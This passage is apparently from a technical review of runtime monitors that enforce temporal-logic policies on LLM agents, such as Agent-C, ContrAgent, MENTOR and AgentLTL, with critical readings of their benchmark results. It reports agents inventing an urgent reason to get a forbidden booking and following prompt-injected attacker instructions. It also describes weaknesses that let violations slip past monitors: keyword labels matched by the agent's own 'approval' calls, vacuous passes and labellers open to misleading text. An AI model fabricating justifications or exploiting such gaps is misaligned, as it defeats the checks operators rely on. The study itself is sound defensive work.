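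Kamath and colleagues ran three trials on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They also wrote 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent followed the specified policies. Utility is the share of runs in which it followed them and completed the task.

The strongest agents in the test were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both released in the second half of 2025. Their scores on the ordinary tasks are below, first without Agent-C and then with it.

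| Agent and domain | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

On the adversarial retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 conformed in only 23.5% of runs without Agent-C, and GPT-5 in 70.6%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%.

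In Kamath and colleagues' headline figures, conformance rises from 77.4% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages match the detailed results if the ordinary and adversarial tasks are pooled. The 34 adversarial tasks are 17% of the pool but account for about half of Sonnet's violations, so the 77.4% understates how well Sonnet follows the policy with ordinary customers.

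In the headline figures, utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. These figures are hard to reconcile with the detailed results. Weighting the two domains by their number of tasks gives a rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, or about three percentage points for each model.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with two other safeguards, using open-weight Qwen3 models from 2025 as agents. AgentSpec is a rule-based monitor in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. It appeared at ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference, according to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). DynaGuard is an 8-billion-parameter language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call. The table gives the results on ordinary tasks for the largest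 of these Qwen3 models, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Safeguard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard rejected many legitimate calls, which helps explain its low utility. AgentSpec did considerably better and slightly exceeded Agent-C's utility on the airline tasks, though AgentSpec's result depends on how well Kamath and colleagues expressed the policy in its language. They left both baselines out of the Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tests on the grounds that neither can guarantee conformance, so we don't know from this study how much a simpler monitor would have helped the stronger agents.

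The checks also slowed the agent. With the same Qwen3 model, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no safeguard.

### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues say they measured conformance by analysing the trace after each run. In their methodology, they do not say whether this analysis used the formulas that Agent-C enforced or a separate check. They describe no human labelling of conformance, and their definition of the metric refers to "the policies specified".

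If the scoring used the same formulas that Agent-C enforced, the theorem predicts a score of 100% for sessions that end normally. The score would still show that Agent-C intercepted the calls and that the solver gave correct answers in time, but not that the formulas capture the written policy. For example, if someone had left the ownership condition out of the rule for opening orders, Agent-C would have let Sophia open Ethan's order, and the run would still have counted as conforming.

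The added confirmation tool could also distort the comparison. An agent that asks the customer for confirmation but doesn't call `action_confirmed` leaves the same tool-call trace as an agent that never asks. If the scoring relied on that call, some of the violations by unrestricted agents were cases where the agent obtained confirmation but didn't record it.

Utility is more independent evidence, because it includes τ-bench's own test of whether the agent completed the task. But it also requires conformance, so a run that completed the task while breaking a rule counts as a failure. Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of ordinary retail runs, and its utility there rose by 3.9 points with Agent-C. The whole increase could come from runs that would have completed the task anyway and now do so without breaking a rule. That would be an improvement, but it wouldn't show that blocking helps an agent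 complete more tasks.

Agent-C's harm rate was 0% throughout, whereas unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29.4% of adversarial retail runs. Kamath and colleagues define harm in two ways. In their list of metrics, a run counts as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy, so 100% conformance implies 0% harm. Elsewhere, they define harm by a hand-written list of malicious calls for each task. The 0% would be stronger evidence under this second definition, because it would not depend on the formulas.

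### ContrAgent's predicates

ContrAgent is the system of Xiao and colleagues from which the earlier example of a $42 refund limit came. Its formulas use a fixed table of about twenty kinds of predicate. A designer chooses a kind and fills in the details, such as a tool's name, an argument or a text pattern. These are some of them:

| Predicate | True when | When the monitor knows |
|---|---|---|
| Call(T) | the agent calls tool T | before the call runs |
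| ArgHas(T, f, p) | argument f of T matches pattern p | before the call runs |
| Num(T, f) ≤ c | the number in argument f is at most c | before the call runs |
| Cnt(T) ≤ c | the agent has called T at most c times | before the call runs |
| Match(f, k) | field f equals a stored value k | before the call runs |
| OutHas(T, p) | the result of T matches pattern p | after the tool returns |

The last column determines what a rule can prevent. Earlier, the shop's `approve` tool could return "denied" and the proposition *approve* would still be true. With ContrAgent the shop could write

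¬Call(refund) W OutHas(approve, "approved")

The approval result is already in the trace when the agent proposes a refund, so the monitor can block the refund. A rule about the refund tool's own result cannot prevent a bad refund, because that result arrives only after the tool has run. The monitor also reads only the returned text, so no pattern would reveal the disclosure in run C.

ContrAgent has no general equivalent of Agent-C's queries to stored data, but it can compare an argument with a stored context value. It could therefore check ownership if the application first stored the owner's identifier in the context.

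### Assumptions and guarantees

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two formulas. The assumption describes what the agent's environment must do, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do in return. In Xiao and colleagues' example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

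To separate the two, ContrAgent divides the predicates by who controls them. The agent controls its calls and arguments, while tool results, user messages and permissions belong to the environment. The assumption may use only environment predicates. A complete session satisfies the contract if

assumption → guarantee

This helps an operator find out what went wrong. If the policy service returned invalid data, the fault is in the service, even if the agent then refunded too much. Without the assumption, the monitor would report only that the agent broke its limit. But the implication also lets a complete session pass vacuously when the assumption is false, whatever the agent did. During a live run, ContrAgent reduces this risk by rejecting events that permanently violate an assumption as well as those that violate a guarantee.

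ContrAgent checks the two formulas with separate automata. At each action it evaluates the predicates, including any comparisons with counters, and then advances both automata on the resulting truth values. The automata remain finite because the counters are kept outside them.

ContrAgent also checks each contract separately, unlike Agent-C. In the booking example, it would allow the cancellation after payment, because each of the two rules could still hold on its own. Before deployment, ContrAgent tests whether all contracts can hold together, but the booking rules pass this test because a customer who pays and collects a ticket satisfies both.

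### Results on SOPBench

Xiao and colleagues' live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow standard operating procedures in seven domains, including banking, healthcare and a university. In some tasks the agent is asked for an action the procedure permits, and in others for one it forbids. Success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action does not happen. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025, on 40 tasks per domain, with three trials.

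| Condition | Mean success | Mean safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure, no monitor | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates the benefit of blocking, because the agent in the first row had never seen the procedure. A company would normally put the procedure in the prompt, and doing that alone achieved 94% safety. Blocking has a larger advantage over prompting in success, 90% against 64%, because the prompted agent refused many requests that the procedure permitted.

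This advantage grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted requests, while the agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. ContrAgent's safety also depended less on the quality of the agent. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety rate fell to 45% with prompting but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate still fell to 68%, because a monitor doesn't make the agent more capable of doing the task.

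In the healthcare domain, success fell from 90% without a monitor to 83% with ContrAgent, an effect that would not show up in a replay. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent not trying again after being blocked, even though it received an explanation and was allowed to retry.

ContrAgent's safety was below 100% only in the university domain, where it scored 83% on safety and 100% on success. According to Xiao and colleagues, the agent made a permitted change to a target, but SOPBench scores outcomes and could not distinguish this change from the forbidden one. A monitor with too few propositions has the same problem, because two different runs can look the same in its record. If this explains all the failures, ContrAgent's true safety was higher than its score.

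I find these results more informative than Agent-C's conformance scores because the labels and outcome judgments came from the benchmark. But Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the structured procedures that accompany the benchmark's tasks, so the test shows little about whether contracts derived from an ordinary policy document would be right. In replays of recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models and model versions, the contracts caught only about 75% of unsafe runs.

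Two of the three authors, Yifeng Xiao and Johnna Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and the implementation began as a derivative of the company's open-source runtime. Both therefore have an interest in the result, although the code is public and other researchers can repeat the test.

### Time limits and several agents

Neither test covers rules with a time limit, and both involve a single agent. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses both gaps by putting an MFOTL monitor inside systems of several cooperating agents. The agents may send each other only messages with predefined fields, and Maris represents each message or tool call as a timestamped predicate. Before an action takes effect, Maris adds it to a copy of the log and runs MonPoly, an existing MFOTL monitor, on that copy. If the action would violate a policy, Maris can block it, mask some of its fields or only log a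 warning.

In one example, agents at a hospital find patients and send them messages. A policy requires a patient search within the hour before any message:

send_messages(agent, template, patients) → ∃ analyst, condition, ages. P≤1h search(analyst, condition, ages)

This formula doesn't connect the patients in the message with those in the search. After a search for people at risk of colon cancer, the policy would allow a message to any other group of patients for the next hour. The monitor supports variables that could make this connection, but only if the policy uses them and the log records which patients the search returned.

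Cui and colleagues tested Maris with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on three sets of 20 tasks. They simulated compromised agents and tools. Some only read incoming messages, and others injected instructions. Maris reduced the attack success rate to 0% and increased running time by an average of 4.87%. They counted only violations of the policies Maris enforced, so a message to the wrong patients shortly after a search would not have counted.

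### Tests with newer models

The Agent-C and ContrAgent tests used agents from 2025. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, both from 2026, along with two models from late 2025. Soteria has the agent write a plan and verifies it against formal rules before any tool runs. A monitor then checks each call and blocks violations, and the plan helps the agent find another way to finish.

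The airline and retail tasks came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. He and colleagues report completion with and without the requirement to follow the rules, which Kamath and colleagues do not. Opus 4.6 achieved these results:

| Safeguard | Airline: completed | Airline: completed without violation | Retail: completed | Retail: completed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
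| AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Without a monitor, even this stronger model broke a rule in 18% of airline tasks. AgentSpec reduced this only to 14%, and on the retail tasks the agent completed fewer requests with AgentSpec than without it.

Soteria's conformance was 100% for every model, but He and colleagues define conformance as satisfying their own rules. They also report correcting wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results. A monitor that perfectly enforced the first version of the rules would have enforced its mistakes too. AgentSpec scored lower partly because its rules differed from those He and colleagues used for scoring.

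Most of Soteria's advantage in completing tasks may not come from blocking. He and colleagues measured the monitor's contribution separately for two smaller models on the airline tasks by adding it to an agent that already had verified plans. For GPT-5.4 mini, completion rose from 54% to 60%, and completion without violations rose from 50% to 60%. For Gemini 3 Flash, completion stayed at 62%, while completion without violations rose from 38% to 62%. The monitor mainly turned rule-breaking completions into compliant ones, which supports the cautious reading of Agent-C's utility gains.

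In other tests, blocking helped less or reduced the number of tasks completed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports no significant effect from its own gates on τ²-bench. On 43 longer tasks with files and documents, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without safeguards, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without violations.

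## Live tests of guidance and scoring: MENTOR and AgentLTL

After a monitor blocks a call, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task, and in some of ContrAgent's healthcare tasks it did not try. MENTOR (October 2026) therefore accompanies each block with advice about the next step. AgentLTL (July 2026) uses temporal rules both to block calls and to score whole runs, and the score can serve as a reward in training. Both systems also try to read content that tool names don't show, MENTOR with a second language model and AgentLTL with hand-written predicates.

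### Order in LTL, arguments in a solver

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) explains its system with the example of a company's travel manual. The agent must check the distance before any booking, may not book flights of less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason.

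The rules about distance concern the order of events, so they become LTL formulas. For a route from x to y they are

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y))

An agent could satisfy both by checking the distance and stopping. A third formula therefore requires a booking that the tool's result confirms:

F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y))

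MENTOR keeps a separate copy of these formulas for each route, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. In the shop example, keeping a separate copy for each order would distinguish run A from run B, in which the agent approves order 1 but refunds order 2.

The rule about business class restricts the value of an argument. Plain LTL would need a proposition for every possible value, which is impractical for free text. MENTOR instead writes the rule as a constraint for Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses:

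class = business → business_allowed

Here *business_allowed* is a yes-or-no value that MENTOR computes from the session history. Such constraints can also compare an argument with earlier results, for instance to require that a customer number appeared in a lookup. This is a limited check on provenance, because it establishes that the lookup returned the same value but not that the agent took the value from there.

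### The game between agent and tools

MENTOR compiles the LTL formulas into a finite graph and treats the session as a game on it, in which the agent chooses each call and the environment determines the result. Each position in the graph stores what the rest of the session must satisfy, much like the remaining formula in formula progression. A special call, `done`, ends the session.

At each position, MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable. It marks a call as progressing if the call brings an open obligation closer to completion. The method comes from *Follow the STARs* (2025), which applied it to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The three travel formulas give these marks:

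| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance not yet checked | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
| Distance under 500 km | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| Distance 500 km or more | `done` | `book_train`, `book_flight` |
| Booking confirmed | none | `done` |

MENTOR's safe calls, like Agent-C's, leave a compliant ending possible but do not guarantee it, since an airline could reject every booking. MENTOR adds progress marks, which do not restrict the agent's choice among safe calls.

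### A blocked call and an allowed one

Suppose the agent has checked the distance, which is 700 km, and now proposes `book_flight` in business class. The graph marks `book_flight` as progressing, so the order of calls is fine. But the user gave no urgent reason, so *business_allowed* is false and the argument constraint fails. MENTOR blocks the call, uses Z3 to find argument values that satisfy the constraints on this route, and returns the violated rule with a suggested economy booking.

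The agent then proposes the economy booking. This call passes both checks, the tool runs and confirms the booking, and the obligation is complete. The agent can now call `done`.

The suggestion mattered in the tests. In one business-class task, the booking tool rejected the request with a message that an urgent reason was necessary, and agents without a monitor often invented one. AgentSpec blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. In another task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because of a confirmation rule that did not apply. With MENTOR, an agent invented a reason in only one run of the business-class task, and MENTOR blocked that call because the reason did not come from the user.

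MENTOR can deliver its advice as text in the tool's output. After an allowed call, the text also lists any open obligations. MENTOR rejects `done` while an obligation is open, but only up to a limit (25 calls in the main tests), so an agent can still end a session with an obligation unmet.

With open-weight models, MENTOR can also change next-token probabilities. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names, adds ηb for tokens that continue a progressing call, and rescales the result. In the tests, η was 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows with each step in which the agent does not make the progressing call.

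For example, suppose that after the distance check the model would begin its next call with "check" (probability 0.6) or "book" (0.4). The boost raises "book" to 0.9 out of 1.5, or 60%. If the agent checks the distance again, b rises to 2, and the same initial probabilities give "book" 1.4 out of 2.0, or 70%. MENTOR masks the values of each argument separately, which can let an unsafe combination through, so it also checks the complete call.

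### The labeller

Many tools return ordinary prose. `check_distance` might answer that two cities are "roughly 700 km apart", but the formulas require a truth value for *distance_small*. MENTOR gives such text to a language model, the labeller, which assigns it at most one label from a small set. Before the first call, the labeller also turns the user's request into a structured event with the origin, destination, class and urgency.

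The labelling lets MENTOR apply a rule to something the user said in their own words, whereas Agent-C's events omit the customer's messages and ContrAgent searches results for text patterns. However, MENTOR's verdict depends on labels that may be wrong, even though every later step is deterministic.

If the true distance is 400 km and the labeller chooses "500 km or more", MENTOR allows a flight that the manual forbids. With the formulas above, MENTOR also allows the flight if the labeller returns no label. The call itself makes *checked_distance* true, but *distance_small* is false without a label, so the ban on short flights holds vacuously. The opposite mistake, labelling 700 km as less than 500, blocks every later flight on that route, because the inner G in the formula applies to all later steps.

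### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues measured Pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run of every task would score only about 33% (0.8⁵).

Most tests used four domains of *MANTRA*, a benchmark from the same researchers (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026). They had language models write checks on the calls and arguments for each task and, separately, a formal model of the procedure. A solver then searched for traces on which the checks and the formal model disagreed, so that the language models could fix the disagreements. MENTOR is scored on these checks rather than its own formulas, which makes the result more independent. But language models wrote both the checks and the formulas from the same manuals, so a shared misreading could go unnoticed.

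These are the results for two small commercial models, with MENTOR's advice delivered as text. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Domain (tasks) | GPT-5.4 mini alone | with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62 ± 7% | 77 ± 6% | 64 ± 7% | 72 ± 7% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49 ± 8% | 63 ± 7% | 58 ± 8% | 72 ± 7% |
| τ²-retail (57) | 21 ± 5% | 40 ± 7% | 23 ± 6% | 26 ± 6% |
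| τ²-airline (44) | 34 ± 7% | 61 ± 7% | 55 ± 8% | 64 ± 7% |

All eight scores rose. If we treat the two conditions as independent, only GPT-5.4 mini's gains in retail and airline exceed two standard errors of the difference. A task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, because both conditions used the same tasks.

MENTOR seems to have made the agents more consistent without increasing the number of tasks they could solve. On τ²-airline, GPT-5.4 mini solved 73% of tasks at least once in five runs without MENTOR and 70% with it, but its average success rate per run rose from 47% to 65%. This consistency is useful to a company that runs the same workflow every day.

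Open-weight agents also improved, but the best way to deliver the guidance varied. On MANTRA, the small Llama 3.1 model often failed to follow the text guidance and repeated blocked calls, so changing its token probabilities worked better. On the banking tasks of AgentOrca, another name for the SOPBench used to test ContrAgent, the same model rose from 0% to 76% with text but only to 43% with token changes. MENTOR did not always beat the alternatives. With Qwen3.6 as the agent on the Operations tasks, AgentSpec averaged a per-run success rate of 84%, against 79% for MENTOR with text.

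### What a poor labeller does

Anand and colleagues also ran tests in which they changed only the labeller in MENTOR. This table gives Pass^3, the same measure with three runs, for two open-weight agents.

| Labeller | Sneaky Sasquatch: Qwen3 | Sneaky Sasquatch: Gemma 4 | τ²-retail: Qwen3 | τ²-retail: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80 ± 6% | 79 ± 6% | 35 ± 6% | 31 ± 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70 ± 7% | 62 ± 7% | 39 ± 6% | 33 ± 6% |
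| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68 ± 7% | 60 ± 7% | 44 ± 6% | 28 ± 5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 2 ± 2% | 9 ± 4% | 40 ± 7% | 25 ± 6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 ± 2% | 5 ± 3% | 44 ± 7% | 28 ± 6% |

On Sneaky Sasquatch, agents did much worse with a monitor that relied on a poor labeller than with no monitor. Without MENTOR, Qwen3 scored 33% and Gemma 4 scored 23%, even on the stricter Pass^5. A second table gives 44% and 42% for the same condition, which makes the size of MENTOR's gains less certain, but these higher baselines would make a poor labeller look even worse by comparison. In retail, the choice of labeller made little difference, presumably because less depended on reading prose.

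The fine-tuned labeller's results are encouraging. Anand and colleagues trained this 4-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-4.1, and it performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini on benchmarks left out of its training. None of these tests used tool output written to mislead the labeller, but an attacker who controls a web page or an email could try to mislead it this way.

### An evaluator that ignored arguments

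Anand and colleagues excluded another benchmark, *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), from their main results because they found a flaw in its scoring. It is built from synthetic industrial procedures, and its tools draw on a stored dataset. It is unrelated to SOPBench, despite the similar name.

In the patient-intake tasks used to test MENTOR, the agent looks up facts such as a patient's insurance status and then passes them to `registerPatient`. The simulated tool ignores these arguments and returns the stored correct answer for the patient, and the evaluator checks only tool outputs. An agent can therefore register a patient with the wrong insurance status and still get a perfect score. Without a monitor, this happened in 68% of the runs scored as successful for Qwen3 and 48% of those for Llama 3.1. It happened in none of the successful runs with MENTOR's text advice, because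 one of MENTOR's rules compares the arguments with the lookup results.

MENTOR acts only on tool calls, and Anand and colleagues say it cannot ensure that the agent's text replies are correct. They therefore consider it unsuitable for settings where the agent has to interact with people, which would rule out the shop's support agent in its present form. A monitor of this kind would not detect the error if the agent booked the right flight and then told the traveller the wrong departure time.

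### AgentLTL's language

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each call with its name, arguments, result and position. Their formulas can ask whether the agent called a tool with certain arguments, whether it received a certain result, or how often it made a call. They can also quantify over values that appear in the trace. For the shop, we could write

∀x ∈ refunded(τ). CalledWith(approve, {order: x})

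where *refunded(τ)* is the list of order numbers in the trace's refund calls. AgentLTL substitutes each number into the formula and checks the results one by one. In run B the list contains only order 2, which the agent never approved, so the formula is false. If the list is empty, the formula is vacuously true.

This formula does not require the approval to come first. AgentLTL has ordering predicates for that, but Before(approve, refund) compares only the first call to each tool. It is also false if either call is missing, so on its own it would fail a session without a refund. A designer can also write a predicate in ordinary code that can read the whole trace and returns yes or no. Such a predicate could compare the positions of the calls for each order, or search a result for particular words.

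### The compliance score

AgentLTL gives each constraint a weight and computes the share of the total weight that the run satisfies:

C = 1 − (weight of violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints)

In the experiments, a constraint on the overall order of calls has weight 4. Constraints on the order of pairs of calls and on the number of calls have weight 3. Constraints on choosing the right branch have weight 2, those on arguments taken from the prompt have weight 1.5, and those on exact arguments have weight 1.

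One of Elkoussy and Perez's example runs has six constraints with weights 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 17. The run satisfies all of them and scores 1. If the agent had violated only the constraint with weight 4, the score would have been 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76. Partial scores are useful in training because a partly correct run scores higher than a completely wrong one, but they are much less useful as a safety verdict. A shop agent that broke only the rule "no refund before approval" could also score 0.76, even though it had already refunded the customer.

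### Which constraints AgentLTL can check online

AgentLTL can block a call only if the call would make a constraint permanently false, so it leaves response rules and other "eventually" requirements to the final score. Blocking can enforce only the upper limit of an exact count. If the procedure requires exactly three uses of a tool, the monitor can block a fourth, but it can't detect a missing use until the run ends.

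By this standard, AgentLTL should not be able to enforce two of its layers as Elkoussy and Perez define them. CalledWith requires at least one matching call, and the predicate for overall order requires certain calls in sequence, with anything in between. An agent can always add the missing calls later, so neither predicate can become permanently false. Yet the layers that use these predicates produced about 92% of the interventions in one experiment. The check that ran was therefore presumably stricter than the published definitions, and may have blocked calls that could still have led to a compliant run.

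### Three settings, seven models

The benchmark consists of arithmetic procedures with neutrally named tools such as `tool_a`. A typical task is to fetch a list of numbers, process the even and odd ones differently, and add up the results. A program computes a correct trace for each task and derives the constraints from it, so nobody has to translate a written policy.

Seven models each did 360 runs in every setting. In the baseline, AgentLTL only scored each run after it finished. In block-and-warn, it blocked a violating call with a warning but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In soft-block, repeating the call did not get it through, and repeated violations ended the run.

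| Model | Compliance: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
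| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. In Elkoussy and Perez's table, soft-block had the lowest compliance for three models. They write that it was the worst setting for four, but the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did slightly worse in the baseline. They attribute soft-block's poor results to ending runs before the agent could recover.

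Block-and-warn raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, but only Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved. The other five models gave fewer correct answers than in the baseline, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most, 23 points. Some of its baseline violations may have been harmless, because the constraints come from a single reference trace and a different order of calls can give the same sum. If the monitor also blocked acceptable calls, that would help explain why strong models lost accuracy.

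### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 tasks. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and answer correctness and similarity to the reference trace made up a quarter each.

On 39 tasks with procedures that were not in the training set, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. Accuracy also rose by 38 points on tasks with unfamiliar tool names, which suggests that the model learned something about following procedures rather than memorising names. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 while accuracy rose from 13.4% to 57.2%.

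These gains are large, but they come from one small model in one artificial environment. There was no comparison run without the compliance term, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the temporal rules and how much from rewarding correct answers and similar traces.

### Did the answer come from the tools?

In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used a hand-written predicate to test whether an agent's answer rested on what it had read. The agents had to find where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python projects. The predicate extracts the file paths and names from the final answer with text patterns, and requires each to appear in the material the agent retrieved:

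∀e ∈ ent(answer). e ∈ out(τ)

In practice, only files that the agent opened count, not paths it only saw in a directory listing. Across 1,917 traces from three models, no combination of model and prompt produced answers that were both correct and grounded in this sense more than 4.1% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs, but none of those answers was grounded.

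Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models were recalling popular projects from their training data, but their detailed figures do not fit this well. With the ordinary prompt, the models answered 52% of questions correctly on the least popular projects and 24% on the most popular, though the main text describes the opposite trend. Guessing from the directory tree may better explain many of the ungrounded answers.

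A stricter prompt required the agents to answer only from files they had read, or to refuse. The share of grounded runs rose, but a refusal passes vacuously because it mentions no files or functions. For Qwen3.5-397B, 92% of the runs that passed under the strict prompt were refusals.

The predicate also agreed poorly with a language model that judged whether the trace supported the answer. The two gave the same verdict on 77.6% of traces, which sounds reasonable until we calculate what chance would produce. The predicate passed 20.9% of traces and the judge 6.4%, so two unrelated tests with these rates would agree on

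0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 75.4%

of traces. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is therefore only 0.09. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the predicate as necessary but not sufficient. But the same figures imply that both tests passed only about 2.5% of traces, while the judge alone passed about 4%. Most of the answers that the judge accepted had thus failed the predicate, perhaps because the judge could also use directory listings.

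### A learned labeller or hand-written predicates

The labeller and the hand-written predicate fail in different ways. Suppose the shop's `approve` tool returns "This refund has not been approved". A predicate that searches for the word "approved" accepts this every time, but an engineer who notices the mistake can correct it permanently. A good labeller would probably read the sentence correctly even if no one had anticipated it, but it may read a similar sentence differently tomorrow, and there is no single line of code to fix.

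GPT-4.1 cost only 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per MANTRA task as a labeller, so price is a minor concern. The Sneaky Sasquatch ablation is a better reason for caution, because changing only the labeller moved an agent from 80% to 2%. A company that uses a labeller should test it on its own tools' output before letting it decide what to block. If the company controls the tool, it can often avoid the problem by making the tool return a separate status field, which a simple predicate can read reliably. Neither a labeller nor a status field would detect the disclosure in run C, because the tool's result doesn't mention it.

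## Replays of recorded runs: missing approvals, missing times and harmful text

Replaying recorded runs takes few resources and lets researchers compare many rules on the same runs. The collections they replay usually come with labels for which runs were harmful, so they can also score a monitor against other people's judgments. The conformance figures for Soteria, by contrast, came from its researchers' own rules.

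A replay shows whether a rule fires on a run, and at which call, but not how the agent would have reacted to a block. To calculate success rates from replays, Xiao and colleagues assume that a blocked call stops an attack and makes a harmless task fail. This may overcount stopped attacks, since an agent that follows an attacker's text might try again with another tool. It may also overcount failed tasks, since an agent may correct its call and finish the task, as some did with MENTOR's advice.

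### Five rules for any agent

Kekatos and colleagues replayed three public collections. AgentDojo simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office, where the material agents read contains an attacker's hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Its roughly 36,700 recorded runs are labelled for whether the attacker and the user each got what they wanted. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a series of calls that look harmless individually, with the last one causing the harm. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behavior, labelled safe or unsafe.

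They wrote five generic rules in MFOTL, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action. For destructive actions the rule is

∀a G(destructive(a) → P approved(a))

and the other four replace *destructive* with another class. To assign a call to a class, the labelling searches the tool's name for keywords.

| Class of action | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|
| Destroying or cancelling | delete, cancel, purge |
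| Removing a protection | disable, unlock, bypass |
| Committing money | transfer, payment, purchase |
| Sending data out | send_email, share, upload |
| Operating or configuring a device | set_, execute, update_ |
| Approval (the condition) | confirm, consent, verify |

Chain 395 in STAC consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two match no keyword and are dropped. The other two count as an approval followed by a destructive action, so the monitor reports no violation. This is a miss, because every STAC chain is an attack. The agent itself made the "approval" call, as with the confirmations in Agent-C, so the call doesn't show that any person agreed to the deletion.

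In the version for STAC, the variable *a* holds only the chain's number, so one approval covers every later risky action in that chain. The shop's propositional rule had the same weakness, because one approval cleared all later refunds.

Keywords can match the wrong tools in ways that are hard to foresee. The first version of the approval list contained "ack", for tools that acknowledge something. It also matched "slack", so each call to `invite_user_to_slack` counted as an approval and stopped all five rules from firing for the rest of the run. The financial keyword "transaction" matched tools that only list past transactions. Kekatos and colleagues found and corrected these errors, which raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered benign firing from 31.7% to 29.3%.

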